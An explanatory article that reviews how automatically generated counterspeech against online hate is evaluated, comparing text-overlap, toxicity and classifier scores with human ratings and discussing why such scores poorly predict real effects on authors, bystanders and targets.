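# Judging Counterspeech: Text Quality Scores and Real-World Effects

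## What counterspeech is meant to do, and two ways of judging it

Counterspeech is a reply or message that challenges hateful speech, or tries to reduce its harm, without removing it. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for it in a 1927 opinion, arguing that when there is time for discussion, the remedy for harmful speech is more speech. Social media platforms still usually delete the post or suspend the account, which draws accusations of censorship. Charities train staff to write counterspeech, volunteers have formed groups with thousands of members to write it, and since about 2019 computer scientists have built systems that generate it automatically. The builders of these systems need a way to test whether a reply is good. Most current tests examine the reply's wording, although its purpose is to influence the people who read it.

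Neither hate speech nor counterspeech has a settled definition. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech broadly, as communication that attacks people, or speaks of them in a demeaning or discriminatory way, because of their religion, ethnicity, race, gender or some other part of their identity. This definition doesn't cover attacks on a state or a religious doctrine. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. It prohibits incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which is a narrower category.

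*A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*, a guide for internet users from The Future of Free Speech, gives several rival definitions of counterspeech. The Dangerous Speech Project, an American research group, requires a direct response to a particular piece of speech, and uses "counternarrative" for a free-standing message such as a feminist essay. Others count both as counterspeech. Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024) surveyed 43 studies in *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* and found that computer scientists use the two words interchangeably.

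A disagreement over civility matters more for measurement. The most common definition in that survey requires counterspeech to be non-aggressive and based on evidence, but the Dangerous Speech Project's does not. If civility is part of the definition, finding that a reply is civil confirms only that it is counterspeech, not that it works.

Most lists of strategies go back to Susan Benesch and her collaborators, who studied exchanges on Twitter. Benesch, Ruths and colleagues, in *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, turned what they saw into practical advice, and later researchers have trimmed the list or added to it. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, a review of 100 papers, illustrated the strategies with invented replies to a single invented post, which accuses immigrants of invading and stealing resources. Shortened,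 the main ones run like this:

- Facts: on the whole, migrants pay more into the public purse than they take out.
- Pointing out contradictions: that's a bit rich, given what the British Empire took from its colonies.
- Warning of consequences: hateful posts are illegal, and the police may come to your door.
- Empathy: I know life here is hard at the moment, but immigrants didn't cost you your job.
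- Denouncing: stop the racist slurs, nobody should talk this way.
- Humour: spare a thought for the Spanish on your next trip to the Costa del Sol.

### Three audiences

A public reply reaches up to three audiences, and success means something different for each: the author of the hateful post, bystanders who read the exchange, and the targets, meaning members of the group under attack.

To judge how counterspeech affected the people who wrote hateful posts, Benesch and colleagues looked for an apology, a retraction, or the deletion of the post or account. In one of their cases, a man complained in 2013 that an Arab had won Miss America. Other users told him that the winner was not an Arab and called him a racist, and two days later he apologised. Another sign of success would be less hate from the same account in the following weeks. Deletion is easy to see but hard to interpret. When alumni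 of the University of Illinois warned students that employers could read their abusive posts about the chancellor, many of the students deleted them. Benesch and colleagues caution that people who respond to such warnings may carry on under a pseudonym or somewhere less public.

*Counterspeech*, Buerger's (2024) literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, reports from the project's interviews that most counterspeakers mainly hope to influence the hundreds or thousands of people looking on, rather than the author of the hateful speech. They succeed if bystanders refrain from joining in with the hate, or if some speak up against it. Practitioners especially want to reach the "movable middle", people who read heated arguments without holding firm views on the subject. Benesch and colleagues thought that effects on this audience might well matter more than effects on authors, because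 they are larger in scale. They still concentrated on effects on authors, which were their project's stated goal and easier to study.

For targets, the success of counterspeech depends largely on how it makes them feel. A reply may leave them less afraid and less alone, aware that many people do not share the author's view, and perhaps less inclined to hit back. These effects may not leave a trace on the platform, so researchers have to ask targets about them.

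A reply can succeed with one audience and fail with another. For *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with five charities that deal with online gender-based violence. Participants from two of them favoured sarcasm or shaming against an author with a large following, but a kinder tone towards a young person at risk of radicalisation. One charity suggested using a single reply to shut the author down, point the target to help and educate bystanders. Some charities forbid their staff to engage the author at all. Rating a reply as "good" is therefore incomplete unless the rating specifies the audience, but Dinkar and colleagues knew of no counterspeech dataset that records which audience a reply addresses.

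### How replies came to be machine-written

Writing counterspeech by hand is slow and tiring, so Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019), in *CONAN*, collected examples from which a machine could learn. They worked with three non-governmental organisations, in Britain, France and Italy. Trainers at each organisation wrote short anti-Muslim texts covering the usual arguments. At least 111 operators, already trained in countering hate, then typed replies into an online form during three-hour sessions, taking about eight minutes over each reply. This produced 4,078 pairs of hateful text and expert reply in English, French and Italian. Paraphrases and translations brought the total above 15,000, but the original replies answer only 248 distinct hateful texts.

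Because of how the team collected the data, CONAN contains expert judgement about what a reply should look like but no information about the effect of any reply. In their guidelines, the organisations told operators to think about the effect they wanted before writing. For this exercise, the researchers asked them to follow their intuition and not think too hard, because many varied examples are more useful for machine learning than a few perfect ones. The form also kept the operators' real accounts out of the dataset, which protected them from reprisals but meant that the replies had no hate speech authors, bystanders or targets to affect.

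CONAN also relies heavily on facts, which account for 38 per cent of the strategy labels in English, 37 per cent in French and 47 per cent in Italian. Affiliation (an emotional bond with the author or the target) accounts for no more than 4 per cent in any of the three languages. Yet Benesch and colleagues discourage fact-checking as a way to reach authors, since people committed to a view tend to fit new facts to it. They allow that it may help uninformed bystanders. A model that learns to imitate CONAN will also rely heavily on facts, whichever audience its user has in mind.

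Later datasets extended the design. For Multi-Target CONAN (2021), which has 5,003 pairs about a wider range of groups, a language model drafted the text and people corrected it. The corrections were substantive. For example, one draft described a "rise in hate crimes" that were "down to 28 percent", and the editor changed the figure to "almost doubled". DIALOCONAN (2022) contains 3,059 invented dialogues instead of single replies. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes CONAN-EUS, a version in Basque and Spanish that professionals corrected after machine translation. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that close to half took their hateful posts or replies from an existing dataset, and that 66 per cent of those used a dataset from the CONAN family. Much of the research therefore depends on the judgement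 of a fairly small number of operators.

The systems that generate counterspeech changed faster than the data. The simplest approach finds the stored hateful text that best matches the new post and returns the reply paired with it. Fine-tuning is more flexible and was the most common approach in the survey by Bonaldi and colleagues. Researchers take a general language model and train it further on pairs such as CONAN's until it produces replies in the same style. With recent models, a user can skip fine-tuning and instead prompt the model by describing the task in words and perhaps adding a few examples. Without specific instructions, the models that researchers tested tended to produce general denunciation or correction, but a user can ask for any strategy on the list. The Future of Free Speech has been developing an application that drafts replies in the user's voice. Once a model can produce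 a hundred drafts in the time an operator needed for one, the hard part is choosing among them.

### Intrinsic measures, outcome measures and surrogates

One way to choose is by an intrinsic measure, which scores or rates the reply's text without observing its audience. Some intrinsic measures are automatic, such as a count of the words a reply shares with an expert's, or a classifier's estimate of how rude it sounds. Others are human judgements. To check CONAN, for example, three annotators judged whether hateful text and reply clearly belonged together. They said yes for 85 per cent of the original pairs and 4 per cent of randomly matched ones. That is good evidence that the replies are relevant, but it doesn't show whether they would change anyone.

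An outcome measure compares what people think, feel or do after counterspeech with what they would have thought, felt or done without it. If the outcome is the number of hateful posts an author sends over the next month, the effect of a reply is the expected number with the reply minus the expected number without it, and a negative difference is a success. A fall in hateful posts after a reply does not show that the reply worked, because some authors would have calmed down anyway. Nobody can observe the same author both with and without the reply, so researchers compare groups, ideally formed at random.

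Bonaldi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between intrinsic evaluation and "extrinsic" evaluation, which measures whether a system achieves its wider goals. They found only one extrinsic study, in which researchers asked charity operators how they liked using a tool that suggested replies. It did not observe authors, bystanders or targets. Buerger likewise notes that in most work on automated counterspeech, the researchers defined quality themselves, often as being inoffensive and informative. A division of labour partly explains the lack of extrinsic evaluation. Chung and colleagues observed in their 2024 review that social scientists have mostly studied the impact of messages they wrote or found, while computer scientists have mostly compared the output of systems with a reference text.

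A text score is mainly useful as a surrogate measure, which is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. It works only if replies with better scores tend to have better effects, and this must hold among the replies being compared. For example, a rudeness score might reliably separate insults from courteous replies, and insults might do harm. But if every draft from a modern model is courteous, the remaining differences in score could be noise.

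### From the text to behaviour

At least three steps separate a reply from its effect on behaviour. The text leaves an impression on a reader, the impression may change the reader's attitude, and the new attitude may change what the reader does. Each kind of evidence covers a different part of this sequence.

| Kind of evidence | What it observes |
|---|---|
| Automatic text scores | The text alone |
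| Ratings by people | A rater's impression, sometimes with a guess about how others would react |
| Ratings by language models | A model's estimate of such an impression |
| Controlled experiments on readers | Impressions, attitudes and stated intentions, usually soon after reading |
| Field experiments | What real users do on a platform after random assignment; seldom what they think |
| Studies of real conversations | What people do after real replies, without random assignment |

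A text score can agree fairly well with human raters and still predict poorly what happens on a platform, because the correlation can weaken at each stage from score to impression, attitude and behaviour. As an idealised illustration, if the relations are linear, each stage affects only the next, and the correlation at each of the three steps is 0.5, then the correlation between score and behaviour is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

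Real cases also don't always follow the chain. A warning about employers may lead an author to delete a post without changing their attitude, and a bystander may change their mind without posting anything. For a target, feeling supported is itself the outcome, even before any behaviour changes. Likes, shares and clicks are a kind of behaviour, but they show engagement with the counterspeech, which may or may not go with less hate.

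A reply's effect may also depend on things outside its text, such as whether the replier belongs to the post author's own group, has many followers or few, and is a person or a declared bot. The charities in the focus groups wanted to know how old a post was and how widely it had spread before deciding whether to answer, since a reply to an old post can bring it fresh attention. A reply's visibility also depends on how the platform ranks comments. Facebook ranks them partly by likes and responses, so members of #iamhere, a volunteer network of more than 150,000 people, like one another's replies to raise them and push hateful comments down to where few people will scroll. A score computed only from a reply's words would not account for its position in the thread.

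## Automatic text scores: how they work and why they are used

Most automatic scores for counterspeech were developed for other tasks. BLEU comes from machine translation, ROUGE from summarisation, and toxicity scores from comment moderation. Papers on new systems usually report several scores. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), whose system looks up evidence before it replies, reports ten. A computer can calculate all of them without anyone reading the replies. Four of the scores measure resemblance to another text, three measure repetition and variety, and the rest cover toxicity, the choice of strategy and whether the evidence supports the reply.

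### Overlap with a reference, and with the post

An overlap score compares a machine's reply with a reference, usually a reply that a person wrote to the same post. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share. Precision (P) is the number of shared words divided by the length of the machine's reply, recall (R) is the same number divided by the length of the reference, and F1 combines them:

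ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The result runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they contain the same words in any order.

Suppose somebody posts "People from X only come here to live off the rest of us." The reference reply is "Most people from X who come here work and pay taxes." Two systems answer:

- Reply 1: "Most people from X who come here live off the rest of us."
- Reply 2: "My neighbour moved here from X and she nursed my dad."

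Reply 1 has 13 words and shares seven of them with the 11-word reference (most, people, from, X, who, come, here), so P is 7/13, R is 7/11 and F1 is 0.58. Reply 2 has 11 words and shares four (here, from, X, and), so its F1 is 0.36. Reply 1 scores higher, even though it endorses the hateful post and Reply 2 answers it.

Taking word order into account makes the results worse here. ROUGE-L replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU uses only precision. BLEU-2 multiplies the share of the reply's single words that occur in the reference by the share of its two-word sequences that do, then takes the square root. It also applies a penalty if the reply is shorter than the reference.

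| Score | Reply 1 (endorses the post) | Reply 2 (answers the post) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 against the reference | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L F1 against the reference | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| BLEU-2 against the reference | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 against the post | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Reply 1 scores well because the reference restates the post's claim in order to correct it. Seven of the reference's 11 words lead up to the correction, and only the other four, "work and pay taxes", contradict the post. A system can copy those seven words, make the opposite point and still get most of the score.

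The last row of the table measures relevance as Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) did in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, by a reply's ROUGE score against the toxic post. This makes some sense, since a reply that shares no words with the post may be a stock phrase that would fit under anything. But the surest way to score high is to copy the post, and Reply 1 takes 11 of its 13 words from it. Papers also define relevance differently, and *COUNTERGEDI* (Saha, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used the word for BLEU-2 against the reference. When Cima and colleagues recalculated their relevance scores with other formulas, BLEU gave much the same results as ROUGE, but BERTScore results were largely uncorrelated with either.

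BERTScore is designed to compare words by meaning instead of spelling. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The program pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, then averages the similarities to calculate precision, recall and F1. It can therefore give credit for matching "salary" with "wages", which ROUGE would count as a miss. However, BERTScore still measures resemblance, and two sentences can closely resemble each other while taking opposite sides.

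A system can also get a high overlap score by copying old replies. Saha and colleagues compared two systems on CONAN, the dataset of expert replies. Generate, Prune, Select builds a large pool of candidate replies and picks one that suits the post, while DialoGPT, a small language model, writes each reply word by word. On a scale of 0 to 100, the first system had a BLEU-2 score of 41.5 and DialoGPT 12.7. But on novelty, which runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to show how far replies depart from the training data, the first system scored only 0.18 and DialoGPT 0.84. The first system had apparently stayed close to replies in its training data. This was easy to do because the team split 3,864 pairs at random into training and test sets. The pairs involved only 408 hateful texts, or about nine pairs per text, so most of the hateful texts in the test set would have been in the training data too.

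### Fluency, readability and variety

To score fluency, Saha and colleagues used a classifier trained on sentences marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. Readability can be calculated with a formula alone. The Flesch Reading Ease score is 206.835, minus 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence, minus 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. A higher score means the text is easier to read. Reply 1 and Reply 2 both score about 103, which is very easy.

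Cima and colleagues measured diversity across all of a system's replies by averaging the ROUGE scores for every pair and subtracting the average from 1. A system that always gives the same reply gets 0. A system that produced only Reply 1 and Reply 2 would get 0.75, even though one of them endorses the post.

Three papers use the name "repetition rate" for different measures, so readers can't compare their numbers. In *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (2024), it is based on short word sequences that recur across the generated text. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), it is the share of replies that exactly duplicate another reply, and in *Counter with Evidence!* it is calculated from the proportion of distinct words. *Counter with Evidence!* also defines novelty as distance from the reference text, but treats closeness to reference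 text as a merit in other scores, so a system that improves on one will tend to do worse on the other.

### Toxicity classifiers and the end of Perspective

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, then scores new text from 0 to 1. Most research has used Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. It was easy to adopt because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and needed only a piece of text. After well-known benchmarks adopted it, using it also let researchers compare new studies with earlier ones.

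The score is hard to interpret. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion", but Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that casts doubt on this effect, in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. The labels also departed slightly from the definition, because annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. The score reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, on the assumption that half of all comments are, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a comment is twice as rude as one scoring 0.4. The service also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so it would have missed an insult at the end of a long reply.

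Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but it will shut down after 31 December, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but replies generated after the shutdown will have no Perspective scores. New studies will have to use another tool, such as the open-source classifier Detoxify, which *Counter with Evidence!* already uses, and their scores will not be comparable with the Perspective scores in older papers.

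A general language model can do the same job, but its answers depend heavily on the question. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used models to label comments from several forums. In a Reddit dataset, 48 per cent of the comments were flagged when the question was about toxicity, and 15 per cent when it was about hate speech. Some of the difference is legitimate, since an insult can be toxic without being hateful. A developer checking whether a reply is "safe" still has to decide which question to ask.

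### Classifiers for tone, strategy and stance

Researchers have built classifiers for many other attributes. Saha and colleagues scored politeness from 0 to 7 and also scored joy, anger, sadness and fear. *Counter with Evidence!* checks whether the reply uses the strategy its system was supposed to choose. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) includes a classifier for whether a text is counterspeech at all, because a good reply that uses a different strategy from the reference may get a low overlap score.

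*Deconstructing Stereotypes* comes closest to testing disagreement. It uses an entailment model, which takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With the hateful post as the first sentence and the reply as the second, a contradiction suggests that the reply opposes the post. This should show that Reply 1 doesn't oppose the post, since "people from X only come here to live off the rest of us" more or less implies the reply. But the model might well label Reply 2 "neither", because a story about a neighbour who nursed somebody's dad doesn't formally contradict a claim about why people come. People understand that the story opposes the post because they know why anyone would tell it in that conversation.

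### The case for automatic scores

Nobody could develop these systems at the current pace if people had to evaluate every reply. Cima and colleagues tried 36 configurations of a language model on 128 toxic comments, producing 4,608 replies. They calculated seven scores for each configuration, combined the resulting rankings into one, and used it to choose six configurations for human raters to judge, along with the unmodified model. They selected 20 typical replies from each, for a total of 140. They included both high-ranked and low-ranked configurations so that the human ratings could test the scores as well as the systems.

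Scores are also repeatable. The same ROUGE program will give the same number for the same two texts every time. Perspective was an exception, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a classifier they can download and keep.

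Automatic scores can also reduce harm to people. Human raters have to read the hateful posts, and *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) gives the emotional strain on them as a reason to automate. Testing an unchecked system on a live platform is even riskier, because someone who has just been abused may see a bad reply. Scoring the text exposes no users to the replies. Even if a score doesn't measure persuasion, it makes sense to screen replies with one before a trial, since a reply that repeats one phrase 20 times or insults the target should not be tested on users.

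The scores can detect such failures. When Cima and colleagues fine-tuned their model on replies to hateful Reddit comments, its output became more toxic and less relevant by their measures. A developer might easily have assumed that training on human-written replies would help.

Finally, a classifier can steer a system as it writes. A language model works word by word, giving each possible next word a probability. Saha and colleagues added a second model that estimates how likely the text is to have some attribute, such as politeness, if it continues with a given word. Their system multiplies the two:

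P(next word) ∝ P(next word in the original model) × P(polite, given the text so far and that word)^ω

The weight ω sets the strength of the steering. A weight of 0 leaves the original model unchanged, and higher values push it further towards words that suggest politeness. The team sensibly measured the result with a different classifier from the one that did the steering. Average politeness rose from 3.91 to 4.54 on CONAN and from 5.14 to 6.11 on a dataset from the social network Gab, while BLEU-2 hardly changed on either dataset. Developers can therefore increase an attribute if they can measure it, though these results don't establish whether they should.

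### Ranking systems with an imperfect classifier

Attribute classifiers make many mistakes, partly because people disagree about the attributes. Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) argue in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* that this matters less than it seems when the aim is to compare systems, because a classifier may misjudge many individual replies and still rank the systems correctly.

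A classifier that makes errors can still rank two systems correctly. In an invented example, system A supplies facts in 90 per cent of its replies when asked for them, and system B does so in 70 per cent. The classifier detects 70 per cent of factual replies and wrongly labels 20 per cent of the others as factual. It therefore labels 65 per cent of A's replies and 55 per cent of B's as factual. Both figures are too low, but A still ranks above B. The order can change if the classifier's error rates differ between the systems. If it detects only half of A's factual replies because A's style is unfamiliar, A's figure drops to 47 per cent, below B's.

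Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order holds. Five annotators labelled 2,728 replies from Multi-Target CONAN for four strategies (facts, denouncing, empathy and pointing out hypocrisy) and for the replier's stance towards the author. The annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa between 0.28 and 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers trained a classifier for each attribute. They then had six language models write 1,000 replies each, with instructions to use a given strategy in half of them and avoid it in the rest. They ranked the models by how well they complied. Two experts, both doctoral students working on hate speech, judged 100 replies from each model to produce a human ranking.

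| Attribute | Classifier's accuracy on labelled replies (macro-F1) | Agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Denouncing | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Facts | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Hypocrisy | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Empathy | 0.81 | positive, not significant |
| Stance | 0.75 | positive, not significant |

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six models make 15 pairs, so τ is 0.87 when exactly one pair is in the wrong order. The hypocrisy classifier was the least accurate of the five but ranked the models almost perfectly. The empathy classifier was much more accurate on single replies, about as good as an average annotator, but its ranking was unreliable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that empathy overlaps more with the other strategies, which makes it less clear what the classifier is detecting. They advise checking a classifier's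 ranking against a human one before using it to compare systems, which seems right. Most of the earlier studies they list didn't do this.

The result shows only that, for three attributes, a classifier can reproduce the experts' ranking of six models by how well they follow an instruction. The top model for denouncing is the one that most reliably denounces when told to. Neither the classifier's scores nor the experts' judgments measured whether denouncing does any good, and Zheng and colleagues also left out fluency, toxicity and appropriateness. A sound ranking of systems also doesn't help a volunteer choose among three drafts, because the classifier's errors cancel out over 1,000 replies but not over three. Six models is also a rather small sample, and the classifier may not correctly rank two versions of the same system for a developer when the difference between them is much smaller.

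A classifier's scores can also depend on whose judgement it has learned. Zheng and colleagues trained further classifiers, each on a single annotator's labels, and used each one to rank 15 models. Most of these rankings agreed at least moderately. For hypocrisy, however, the rankings based on two of the annotators had a correlation of −0.33, so models ranked high by one classifier tended to be ranked low by the other.

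### Problems that show in the text itself

Some weaknesses of these scores are clear without any evidence about readers. The most basic is that a post can have many good replies. Chung and colleagues invented replies to the anti-immigrant post to illustrate the strategies. The denunciation and the warning about the police, in their original wording, have no words in common, so if one were the reference, the other would have a ROUGE-1 score of 0. Adding references helps a little, but experts can't write every good reply in advance, and the unusual ones will always score lowest. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that overlap scores often agree poorly with human ratings, as this weakness would suggest.

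Automatic scores can also mistake a quotation of hate speech for hate speech itself. People rebutting a claim often have to repeat it, as in "the charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers can tell the difference, using pairs of a hateful statement and an expert's reply that mentions its language. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the replies, give or take about 8 points, and missed 37 per cent of the hateful statements. GPT-4, the best model in the test, wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the replies. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the language models' errors, so newer models may well do better, but much of the literature relies on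 Perspective.

If relevance means overlap with the post, quoting the post can therefore improve a reply's relevance score and worsen its toxicity score. The reply's place in a combined ranking depends on how the researcher weights the two scores, not on the quality of the rebuttal.

Some classifiers may also penalise replies that address the author directly. On four forum datasets, *"You" Is Not Toxic* found that Anthropic's model Haiku was more likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained a second-person word such as "you", by 11 to 28 percentage points when asked about toxicity. The effect did not appear in a set of chatbot dialogues, where most turns address the other party anyway. Counterspeech aimed at an author uses "you" far more than a reply written for bystanders needs to. The study did not test counterspeech, but if the same bias affects its scores, a toxicity filter would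 unintentionally favour replies written for bystanders.

A reply can also be polite without opposing hate speech. Saha and colleagues give an example in which someone uses a slur for disabled people. The unsteered model generates a reply calling the word highly offensive. Steering the model towards joy produces a reply that says everybody believes in open-mindedness, wishes the author fun, includes laughter and advises people to keep hydrated. This reply would probably score very high for joy, but it doesn't object to the slur. Reply 1 in the worked example is also courteous and contains no rude words that a toxicity classifier could detect. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate of this kind, which depends on background knowledge.

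A preference for politeness may also favour some strategies over others. Zheng and colleagues labelled 297 of 551 denouncing replies and 223 of 378 replies about hypocrisy as antagonistic towards the author, and factual replies were the least likely to be antagonistic. A developer who keeps only the gentlest drafts will probably end up with more facts and fewer denunciations. That might be a good choice, but the classifier's score doesn't measure whether it is.

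Fluency scores are now little help in choosing between drafts, because nearly every draft passes. They were useful in 2022, when DialoGPT, with 345 million parameters, often lost coherence mid-sentence. Cima and colleagues left fluency and grammar out of their evaluation, reasoning that modern language models already handle both reliably.

### How much the field relies on them

Two recent reviews show how common this kind of evaluation is. In *Beyond automation*, Cosola, Paciello and colleagues (2026) examined 45 studies of AI-assisted counterspeech and found that a significant portion relied on automatic scores. They could name only three studies that ran tests in real-world settings. Their sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because they excluded studies with no human involvement in writing or judging the replies and studies in which the researchers were the only judges.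 They conclude that computational scores alone are not enough to evaluate effectiveness, and recommend adding psychological and behavioural measures suited to the strategy being evaluated.

Dinkar and colleagues describe evaluation methods in the field as "usually intrinsic". In 26 of the 74 studies they reviewed, the researchers themselves or other academics annotated or evaluated the counterspeech. Dinkar and colleagues also worry about the heavy reuse of CONAN and its successors. These datasets are old enough that commercial language models could have seen them in training, so a model might reproduce an expert's reply that it had memorized. They call this speculative, but if it happens, a high overlap score would show only that the model had memorized the reply.

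Cosola and colleagues sort the automatic scores into families. One family, called "effectiveness", includes ratings of argument quality, estimates of whether a reply argues for or against the post, and a "hate mitigation value", all of which are calculated from the text.

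## Ratings by people and by language models

People notice things that these scores miss, such as that Reply 1 in the worked example sides with the hateful post. Bonaldi and colleagues consider human evaluation more reliable because countering hate is so complex, and most of the studies they surveyed used experts or trained annotators for it. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model to do the rating.

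### What raters are asked

The questionnaire that Cima and colleagues used is fairly typical. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read a toxic comment and a reply, then marked from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) how far they accepted six statements:

- Relevance: the reply is relevant to the comment.
- Adequacy: it is suitable as counterspeech.
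- Truthfulness: it is honest and sincere.
- Persuasiveness for the author: it would get the author to rejoin the conversation in a civil way.
- Persuasiveness for the conversation: it would bring the whole discussion back to civility.
- Artificiality: an AI wrote it.

A rater can judge relevance by reading the two texts. Truthfulness here means sincerity, so a false claim in a friendly tone might score well. Adequacy depends on what the rater thinks counterspeech is for. The instructions suggested a purpose by describing counterspeech as a response meant to encourage respectful and constructive communication.

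When raters score the two statements about persuasiveness, they are guessing how a stranger, or a group of strangers, would react to the reply. A 4 doesn't mean that the reply changed the rater's own mind. The scores therefore measure perceived persuasiveness, and testing actual persuasion would require an outcome measure.

Raters' guesses might be wrong for several reasons. Raters are paid to read to the end, and nobody has just corrected them in public. They may find a reply persuasive because it expresses what they already believe, which is a poor guide to its effect on someone who believes the opposite. They also never find out what effect a reply had, so they can't learn from their mistakes. They may still guess well, but a study that collects only guesses can't show whether they do. Cima and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as evidence of perceived potential, not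 of persuasion.

Better-chosen raters would help with some questions. For example, members of the group under attack can say whether a reply would comfort them, which takes less guesswork than predicting how someone else would feel. Researchers seldom seem to choose raters this way, and Dinkar and colleagues found a growing gap between research on counterspeech and the needs of the communities most affected by online abuse.

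### Thirty-six set-ups of one model

Cima and colleagues directly compared automatic scores with human ratings. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that is small and old by 2026 standards. They prompted it to act as a moderator of a Reddit forum and write a brief, respectful reply to a hateful comment. In some set-ups, the prompt also included earlier messages from the conversation, ten of the commenter's past comments, or a summary of the commenter's style and interests. In others, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on Multi-Target CONAN, on human-written interventions from Reddit, or on ordinary replies from five political forums. The 36 set-ups used different combinations of these prompts and fine-tuning data.

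The 128 toxic comments came from the same five forums, 85 of them from r/politics. The researchers selected comments that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above, so the set is mostly obscenity and insults. Much of it would not count as hate speech under the United Nations definition, which requires an attack on someone's identity.

People rated seven set-ups. One was the unmodified model with only the comment in its prompt. The researchers chose the other six from the combined automatic ranking, taking the highest and lowest set-ups in each of three groups: those that used information about the community or conversation, those that used information about the author, and those that used both.

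| Fine-tuned on | Added to the prompt | Automatic ranking | Average length (tokens) | Replies with no sign of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Baseline | 56 | 0% |
| Nothing | Conversation | Lowest, community or conversation | 59 | 0% |
| Nothing | Conversation and author's comments | Lowest, both | 74 | 0% |
| Reddit interventions | Author's comments | Lowest, author | 12 | 35.9% |
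| Multi-Target CONAN and ordinary Reddit replies | Nothing | Highest, community or conversation | 19 | 80.5% |
| Multi-Target CONAN and Reddit interventions | Author's comments | Highest, author | 14 | 65.6% |
| Multi-Target CONAN and ordinary Reddit replies | Conversation and author's comments | Highest, both | 17 | 90.6% |

One group of 2,444 people saw only the comment and the reply. Another group of 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the preceding message and a summary of the author. Each person rated 14 replies covering all seven set-ups.

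Both groups rated the three set-ups without fine-tuning above the four with it on nearly everything. The exception was artificiality, because the fine-tuned models sounded more human. Among people who saw no context, the set-up with the conversation and the author's comments in its prompt did significantly better than the baseline on adequacy and persuading the author. Among people who saw the context, the set-up with only the conversation added did significantly better on persuading the author. Both set-ups had the lowest automatic scores in their groups.

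*Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, emphasised that contextualised replies can significantly outperform generic ones. The 2026 version reports the same for a few simple forms of prompting, but also reports that several other ways of contextualising replies lowered people's ratings.

### How far the two rankings disagree

Cima and colleagues combined each group's ratings into a ranking of the seven set-ups and compared the rankings pair by pair with Kendall's τ:

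τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Seven set-ups make 21 pairs. The two groups of raters put 17 pairs in the same order and four in opposite orders, which gives a τ of 0.62. The automatic ranking had a τ of −0.05 with the raters who saw no context and −0.43 with the raters who saw it. When the researchers replaced ROUGE with BERTScore in the automatic scores, the second figure fell to −0.71.

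With so few pairs, τ can be far from zero by chance. The last column of this table gives the probability that two unrelated rankings of seven items would have a τ at least as far from zero as the one observed.

| Rankings compared | τ | Same order | Opposite order | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without context and raters with it | 0.62 | 17 | 4 | 7% |
| Automatic (ROUGE) and raters without context | −0.05 | 10 | 11 | 100% |
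| Automatic (ROUGE) and raters with context | −0.43 | 6 | 15 | 24% |
| Automatic (BERTScore) and raters with context | −0.71 | 3 | 18 | 3% |

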